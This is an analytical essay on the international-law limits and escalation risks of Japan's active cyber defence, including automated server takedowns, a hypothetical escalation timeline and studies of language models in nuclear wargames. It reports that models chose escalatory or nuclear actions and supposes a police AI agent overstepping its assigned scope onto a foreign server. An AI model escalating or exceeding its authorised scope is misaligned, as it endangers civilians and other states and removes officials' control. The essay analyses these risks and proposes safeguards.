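The Japanese government has told the Diet that it does not expect the measures to cause physical damage or significantly affect the server's normal functions. This supports its claim that the measures are not a use of force, and it could also support an argument that they do not violate sovereignty. If a measure does violate sovereignty, the government would rely on necessity or another recognised justification.

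The expert panel recommended judging case by case whether a measure violates sovereignty, based on its effects, its purpose and the nature of the target, rather than listing violations in advance. It also pointed out that Japan's actions will help shape the law, because customary law develops partly from the conduct of states.

The test in Japanese law is looser than the test for necessity in international law. Article 6-2 of the police law can apply when serious harm to property is likely, while necessity requires a threat to an essential interest of the state, which is a much higher standard. Article 6-2 also allows officers to delete a program when an order to the server's manager would work in time, and necessity would not. An operation could therefore meet every condition in Article 6-2 and still be unlawful under international law.

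Kaido similarly criticised the bill for lacking the conditions in the *Tallinn Manual*. A commentary that he cites requires a high degree of certainty about the planned attack and a last opportunity to prevent it. He is right about the bill's text, but officials can still apply the stricter conditions to each case during the consultation with the foreign minister. Outsiders will find it hard to tell whether they do, because neither the consultation nor the Commission's reasons are public.

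Yamaguchi's 2025 paper reaches a more favourable conclusion than Kaido. It argues that countermeasures or necessity could justify access and neutralisation, but that neither will always be available. It recommends response plans for different kinds of attack, with milder steps before entry, and testing the measures beforehand. Such plans would help Japan show that it had considered the alternatives and was not inventing a justification afterwards. American commanders similarly had to show that they could target only Islamic State's data before they got approval to disrupt the group's online material, some of which shared servers with civilians' data.

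In a December 2025 column for NIDS, Yamaguchi writes that officials must identify the attacker whichever justification they choose. This seems too strong for necessity, which does not legally require it, though knowing the group can still help officials judge how serious and how close the danger is. Yamaguchi also calls for standards on how certain officials must be before they rely on each justification, and for some public explanation. In *能動的サイバー防御の地平*, another NIDS paper, Harada (2025) is more cautious about the whole policy and regards active cyber defence as a realistic response to growing threats but not a cure-all, partly because the law on action in another state's territory is unsettled.

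Yamaguchi suggests that Japan explain its reasons, purpose and legal assessment when it acts against a foreign state's agency, without necessarily revealing its methods. This would make operations harder to keep secret, but silence also has a legal disadvantage, because other governments cannot accept a plea of necessity that Japan has not made to them.

### What automation changes

International law has no general ban on autonomous cyber software. Haataja treats such software as a tool, even when it learns and chooses its own steps, because people set its goal and decide to use it. States may use it freely on their own networks, for example in firewalls that block foreign traffic. Once it has effects in another country, the same rules apply as when an officer carries out the operation manually.

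A state is therefore responsible for what its software does, even if nobody intended it. Haataja explains that a state can violate sovereignty or use force unlawfully without intending to, but that unlawful intervention requires intent. Stuxnet spread to computers outside Iran but did not release its destructive code there. If it had destroyed machines in another country, the states that launched it would have been responsible for that damage too. Software that works out its own methods is harder to predict, so such accidents are more likely.

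If a Japanese police AI agent exceeded its assigned scope by moving from the exporter's server to a second one in another country, Japan could not avoid responsibility by showing that the agent had ignored its instructions. Under the Commission's Article 7, a state is responsible for the conduct of officials who exceed their orders while acting in an official capacity, and it would be odd if delegating the work to software reduced that responsibility. A justification for entering the first server would not cover the second, because Japan would owe the second country a separate obligation.

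Haataja uses an imaginary system called Chaos to examine automatic responses. State A uses it to protect its networks, and when blocking fails, Chaos acts against computers in state B without human approval. Few states would regard only tracing the source as a violation. Disrupting state B's computers would be more likely to violate sovereignty, and causing serious physical damage would probably be a use of force.

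For its response to qualify as self-defence, Chaos would have to establish that state B was responsible, that state B's operation amounted to an armed attack, and that no peaceful or purely defensive measure would be enough. Haataja thinks programmers could write some of these thresholds into the software in advance. Others depend on political and strategic judgements, such as whether a government wants to call an incident an armed attack, and are hard to code. In principle, a response could still be lawful if the system had authority to make these judgements and made them correctly.

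The same argument applies to necessity. Haataja (2024), in *Cyber Operations and Automatic Hack Backs Under International Law on Necessity*, argues that a plea of necessity can justify an automatic entry, but only if the system can assess the plea's strict conditions. Necessity does not require attributing the attack to a state, which would be one of the hardest judgements for software to make. People can settle some of the other conditions beforehand more fully than others.

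For the power operator, officials could decide in advance that the grid is an essential interest and that the operator's security was good enough. They could define imminent danger as, for example, a flood of traffic that will overwhelm the control network within 20 minutes. Software could test one alternative by blocking the traffic and measuring whether the danger falls. It could also alert the hosting company and the other country's police and wait ten minutes for a reply, but silence would not prove that they could not help. A network scan may also fail to reveal that the exporter's server runs a clinic's appointments.

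Conditions set in advance work best when they limit what the software may do. A rule to stop if the server has an unidentified second user would prevent some unlawful entries. A rule to enter whenever five technical measurements exceed set thresholds is riskier, because the entry may be unlawful due to a fact the measurements don't capture. Haataja also recommends limits on where software can spread and a date on which it erases itself.

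Automation looks most useful in an emergency that leaves no time for a person to decide, but such an emergency also leaves little time to find out who else uses the server or whether the other country can act. With more time, people can make these checks, but milder measures are also more likely to work, and necessity may no longer justify entering the server.

Necessity is an even poorer basis for large automated campaigns. An official might approve deleting one program from 700 foreign servers, but it is unlikely that each server poses a grave and imminent danger to an essential interest. Japan could argue that the servers pose that danger together, as a botnet about to attack the grid. It would then have to show that disabling all 700 was necessary and that the operation did not seriously harm an essential interest of any country hosting one of them. For a campaign that only reduces ordinary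 cybercrime, Japan would need those countries' consent or have to rely on the view that negligible effects do not violate sovereignty.

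## Whether disabling servers makes conflict worse

A government that discovers Japanese police on a server in its country may protest, retaliate or let the matter drop. Its choice will probably depend less on Japan's legal arguments than on what its officials think Japan was trying to do. If it retaliates and Japan responds, a police operation can grow into a conflict between states. The political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider, in an interview on the podcast Horns of a Dilemma (2026), distinguished deliberate escalation from inadvertent and accidental escalation. Police who enter a server to stop a crime do not want to start a conflict, so the danger is mainly inadvertent or accidental escalation.

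### Three routes to escalation

The other state may mistake a defensive entry for preparation for an attack, because an officer who enters a server to remove a malicious program starts the same way a saboteur would. Acton warns in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* that a state could take espionage for an attack, or blame its opponent for something a third party did. If criminals crashed a port's computers on the night that Japanese police were in the same network, few people would believe it was a coincidence. Some critics in Japan, including Japan Press Weekly in *Gov’t strategy will allow for constant surveillance of general public* (2025), already argue that entering a foreign server could count as a pre-emptive act of war, and a hostile government could easily make the same argument.

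Disabling a server may also shut down something important, such as a port or hospital. The affected government would then have a reason to respond even if it believed Japan meant no harm.

Automated systems on both sides may also react to each other faster than officials can intervene, even if each system is following its rules correctly. Tsuchiya, the Keio University professor, told News On Japan that incidents that once developed over hours or days may now require a response in less than an hour, and that cyber defence is becoming a contest between AI systems.

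All three routes can occur in one night. Suppose the command server in the Osaka case is in a neighbouring country that has a maritime dispute with Japan, and both countries let software act abroad under rules that officials approved earlier. Japanese law appears to forbid this at present.

| Time | What happens | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | An official in Tokyo approves a plan to delete one malicious program from servers abroad | The official, by excluding machines that have other, unidentified users |
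| Thursday, 02:00 | Japan's software deletes the program. A fuel-scheduling system on the same machine, which a port and the navy share, stops working | An operator in Tokyo, if the software has to report other users before it deletes anything |
| 02:02 | The neighbour's software detects an intruder in a system that supplies its navy, classifies this as preparation for an attack, and disables the Japanese machine that the intruder came from | The neighbour's duty officer, if the software needs approval to act abroad |
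| 02:05 | Japan's software records an attack by a foreign state and enters three more servers in that country, as its rules allow | The operator in Tokyo, if the software halts after an unexpected response |
| 02:30 | The neighbour's officers find four intrusions and a port without fuel deliveries. They put coastal patrols on alert | Either government, by calling the other |
| 03:15 | Japanese ministers hear about the patrols, and only later about the deletion that started it all | The ministers, by explaining the deletion before they move any ships |

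Nobody in either country chose to respond to the other side between 02:00 and 02:30. The most important mistake was leaving a rule out of Monday's plan, and an official had days to notice the omission. Stopping the exchange at 02:05 would have required either a person who reacted within three minutes or software that stopped by itself.

People are in charge again after 02:30. A fair amount of evidence shows how they behave in such situations, and most of it is encouraging.

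### What rival states have done

*Expanding the Dyadic Cyber Incident and Campaign Dataset (DCID)* (Maness, Valeriano and colleagues, 2023) lists 429 publicly known cyber incidents between rival states from 2000 to 2020. In earlier work on the years 2000 to 2014, Valeriano and two colleagues found that states tended to respond only to the less serious incidents. The response was usually within one step of the original incident on the researchers' severity scale. A 2019 Cato Institute paper, which uses data up to 2016, found few attacks that aimed at a dramatic result and concluded that attacks neither led to more attacks nor deterred them.

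States have very rarely answered a cyber operation with physical force. Borghard and Lonergan (2019), in *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation*, knew of two examples: American drone strikes in 2015 in the campaign against Islamic State, and an Israeli airstrike in 2019 on Hamas's hackers. In both cases the target was an armed group, and the strikes did not widen the conflict.

Borghard and Lonergan offer four reasons for this restraint:

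- **Lack of options.** A state that wants to hit back hard needs access to an important target, and getting it can take a long time. Planners at US Cyber Command estimated that the first 90% of any operation consisted of finding the target and fixing its position.
- **Limited effects.** The damage is uncertain and often modest. A program that disables one system may do nothing to another that runs a different version of the same software.
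- **Costs to the attacker.** Using a secret way into a network can reveal it, so the attacker may lose a source of intelligence.
- **Little reason to use force.** Cyber operations seldom do enough harm to make a military response worth its risks.

A cyber operation can replace a military strike. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, the United States responded with a limited cyber operation instead of airstrikes.

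The figure of 429 makes the record look more solid than it is. The record leaves out operations that stayed secret, and it covers rival states, whereas most source servers are in countries that are not rivals of Japan. Researchers also disagree about what to count. *Operationalizing cyber conflict escalation* (2026) criticises earlier work for using the number or severity of incidents as a stand-in for escalation, without rules other researchers could reproduce.

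More operations also create more chances for a rare outcome to occur. Suppose that none of the 429 incidents led to military force. By a standard statistical rule, the true rate could still be as high as 3 divided by 429, or about 0.7%. If entering a server carried that risk, a campaign against 700 foreign servers would lead to military force about five times on average. The real risk is almost certainly much lower, because deleting a criminal's program is milder than most of what rivals do to each other. But 429 incidents are too few to establish that the risk is low enough for a programme that enters hundreds of servers a year.

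### What people choose in surveys and wargames

Experiments fill some of the gaps, because researchers can change one feature of a crisis while keeping the rest the same. In *What Do We Know About Cyber Escalation?* (Atlantic Council, 2019), Benjamin Jensen and Brandon Valeriano report on 2,993 people in the United States, Russia and Israel who advised one fictional nuclear power in a dispute with another. Some read about a crisis that began with a cyber incident, and some could choose cyber responses.

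| Country | De-escalate | Respond in proportion | Escalate |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 39.0% | 51.2% | 9.9% |
| Russia | 51.0% | 33.2% | 15.8% |
| Israel | 47.1% | 47.4% | 5.5% |

A cyber incident at the start made little difference to how many people wanted to escalate. Cyber options may have calmed the Americans, as 110 chose a show of military force when they had no cyber options, compared with 66 when they did. *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (The Monkey Cage, 2018) describes an experiment with 800 people that had a similar result. About 52% chose to de-escalate, and 18% preferred escalatory offensive options.

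Other experiments are less reassuring. *Hitting back or holding back in cyberspace* (Leal and Musgrave, 2023) found that Americans support retaliation in kind for cyberattacks. But in a survey of about 1,000 people reported by The Washington Post, many would not endorse digital retaliation even for a cyberattack as damaging as an airstrike. The wording of the scenarios may explain part of the difference. Support for retaliation does seem to have a limit. An experiment with almost 1,100 Americans, which its researchers described on the politics site Good Authority, found that people would regard a nuclear response to a cyberattack as excessive.

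In *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone*, Sukin and Hedgecock (2026) surveyed American military cadets, who, unlike most of the public, may one day run cyber operations. They asked the cadets how to respond to attacks that the attacker could deny, such as cyber operations, and to attacks it could not. The cadets were more willing to escalate after a deniable attack, but they chose milder measures. If foreign officers think the same way, the Japanese police's silence about individual entries could make retaliation more likely but less severe. However, the cadets were judging aggression, not the removal of a criminal's program.

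### Why the record may not carry over

In past cases, people mostly acted slowly and in secret. Automation changes both conditions and weakens some of the reasons Borghard and Lonergan give for restraint.

When an attack takes months to prepare, officials have time to change their minds. AI agents that can break into networks on their own shorten this period, so a government may have a serious response ready on the first day of a crisis. If access becomes easy to gain, governments will also be less restrained by the fear of losing it. An official with only one secret way into a rival's network thinks hard before using it, but software with hundreds may use them freely unless its rules limit this.

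Secrecy has let governments ignore intrusions they did not want to respond to. Ignoring them gets harder when software enters 700 machines in a week, because some owners will notice and a few will talk to journalists. A government that would have overlooked one intrusion may then feel it has to respond.

Of the reasons to think that disabling servers doesn't make conflict worse, the modest damage is the most likely to still apply once the action is automated. A government has little reason to go to war over a program deleted from a rented server, however quickly software deleted it. Well-designed software could also be less provocative than people in some respects, since it doesn't get angry and can record every command for the other government to inspect. The greatest danger therefore seems to be an operation that affects a military or essential system during an already tense dispute.

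### Language models in wargames

No government has let AI systems run a real crisis, so researchers have simulated one. In an influential 2024 experiment, Rivera and colleagues had five language models play the leaders of eight invented countries for 14 days. One of the three starting situations was a cyberattack. Each day the models chose from 27 actions, from peace talks to nuclear strikes, and the researchers ran each simulation ten times. All five models escalated at first, sometimes suddenly. Peaceful actions were still more common, as *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes, but most of the models occasionally chose a violent or nuclear action.

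In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated part of the experiment with a small model, Mistral-7B, and tested ways to reduce escalation. Telling the model to think about de-escalation before acting cut its average escalation score by 57%, from 6.37 to 2.76. Making its choices less random cut the score by 48%. They conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security work are premature. Their results show that escalation depends partly on how people set up the models, but a lower average does not rule out a rare disaster. With the de-escalation instruction, the model took no nuclear action in ten runs, but a model that took one in a quarter of all runs would still have about a 6% chance of taking none in ten.

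Newer models have not been consistently calmer. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival nuclear powers in 21 games with 329 turns in total. Three of the findings bear on automated cyber defence:

- **Deadlines.** GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. The scenarios also differed in other ways, so the deadline may not explain all of this.
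- **Accidents.** The game sometimes replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one. The opponent saw only the action and could not tell that it was an accident. This happened in 86% of the games.
- **Threats.** Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear threats and strikes. No model ever made a concession, even when it was losing.

In August, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) published *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, a much larger test that used single questions instead of games. They put 9,514 prompts to eight models five times each, which gave about 380,000 answers. In crises, the models recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model, and almost all of these were threats. Models gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43% of the crisis prompts, and in 24% of cases the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and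 a non-nuclear one in others. The models chose a nuclear option in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States.

There are good reasons not to treat these choices as forecasts. A model trained on many novels and strategy books may be writing what a leader in one of them would do. Fixed menus of actions leave out much of what diplomats do, such as asking for more information. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, and point out that some differences between countries may reflect those countries' real policies. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), which reports similar experiments on conflict between states, does not claim that models mirror human leaders. None of the experiments tested an agent that removes malware, and a model that threatens nuclear war in a game may still act carefully when working on a web server.

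The instability is also a weakness in an adviser, whether or not the games predict anything. A government that asked a model how to respond to an intrusion would want the same answer to the same facts. If the advice changes from one run to the next, an official who asks only once cannot know whether it reflects the evidence or chance.

### The case for steady disruption

Supporters of active cyber defence argue that restraint is also risky, because attackers who never lose anything have no reason to stop, and one of their attacks may eventually do enough damage to cause a crisis. Ichida argues that American and British operations since the late 2010s have strengthened deterrence, because attackers now have to consider the risk of retaliation even in peacetime. In November 2021, the head of US Cyber Command acknowledged several months of action against the people behind the ransomware attack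 on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company. In June 2022, he said that the United States had also carried out offensive operations to support Ukraine. Russia made no clear retaliatory cyberattack, and an American intelligence official suggested that Russia wanted to avoid further escalation.

These examples show that a government can admit to such operations without an obvious disaster following. They are weaker evidence of deterrence, because nobody knows what the attackers would otherwise have done, and Russia was occupied with a war.

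Booth and Reddie (2026), in *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?*, designed a wargame to get around this problem. Players chose an action, heard the other players' threats, and could then change their minds before the action took effect. In 394 games with 1,090 players, threats stopped planned cyber operations about as often as planned conventional attacks. However, players rarely tried to deter cyber operations, apparently because they regarded them as inevitable, and threats of cyber retaliation worked less well than nuclear threats. The result supports telling attackers clearly what will happen to them, but players risk less by ignoring a threat in a game than they would in real life.

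The evidence from real operations is mixed. On the day of the 2018 American elections, the United States disabled the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that spread propaganda online. According to The Washington Post, there is no evidence that this deterred Russia from later cyberattacks. Repeated disruption might instead exhaust attackers. Emotet's slow recovery after its takedown gives this idea some support, but new StealC servers keep appearing, which counts against it.

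Deterrence also conflicts with quiet crisis management. An operation can deter an attacker only if the attacker knows about it, but announcing it publicly makes it harder for the host government to ignore. When acting against a criminal group, Japan could reduce this conflict by publishing what it did to the group without naming the country where the server was.

### Limits that could prevent escalation

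The simplest limit is a list of targets that officials and software must leave alone, such as systems for nuclear command, air defence and hospitals. It needs no agreement with anyone, and Acton considers unilateral restraint a workable way to reduce risk in the short term. But these systems are hard to recognise. Acton warns that malware could spread by accident from ordinary military systems to nuclear ones, and Schneider argues in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* that such entangled networks make inadvertent escalation more likely. A rule to stop at any machine with an unidentified second user might have protected the fuel-scheduling system in the example, whereas a list of names would not have.

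Reversible measures limit the damage, but they don't make an intrusion look less threatening. If Japan's software had paused the program and kept a copy of everything it changed, the port might have been working again by 02:10, but the neighbour's software would still have detected an intruder.

Japan could address that misunderstanding by sending the host state the server's address, the fingerprint of the deleted program and a log of its commands as soon as the operation ends. It could also leave a digitally signed note on the machine, which the other government could check against a published key. If the host state is helping the attackers, Japanese officials could leave out how they found the server, but the notice would still reveal that they had found it.

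A hotline lets officials explain what a notice leaves unclear. The United States and Russia agreed on a direct line for cyber incidents in 2013, and since 2024 the United Nations has run a directory of national contact points. Such a line works only if the caller knows what happened and someone with authority answers at any hour. In the example, Japanese ministers would have had little to say at 02:30 because they had not yet heard about the deletion. The software would need to wake them when it received an unexpected response.

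The software should also stop automatically when something unexpected happens, as financial markets already do. During the "flash crash" of May 2010, when American share prices fell steeply within minutes, an exchange automatically paused trading in an important futures contract for five seconds, and prices soon began to recover. A halt in cyber operations would have to last longer, because people need time to find out what happened. If a server goes offline unexpectedly, or someone attacks the software's own machine, the software could suspend every operation in the country involved until an official restarts them.

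A 12-hour halt would make little difference in most campaigns. If source servers stay in use for ten days on average, about 5% of them would disappear before officials could act. If they stay in use for six hours on average, about 86% would. Attackers could also trigger halts on purpose by faking a hostile response, which is a reason to have someone on duty who can review a halt quickly. Letting the software restart itself would be a poor remedy, because an attacker who can fake the response may also be able to fake the all-clear.
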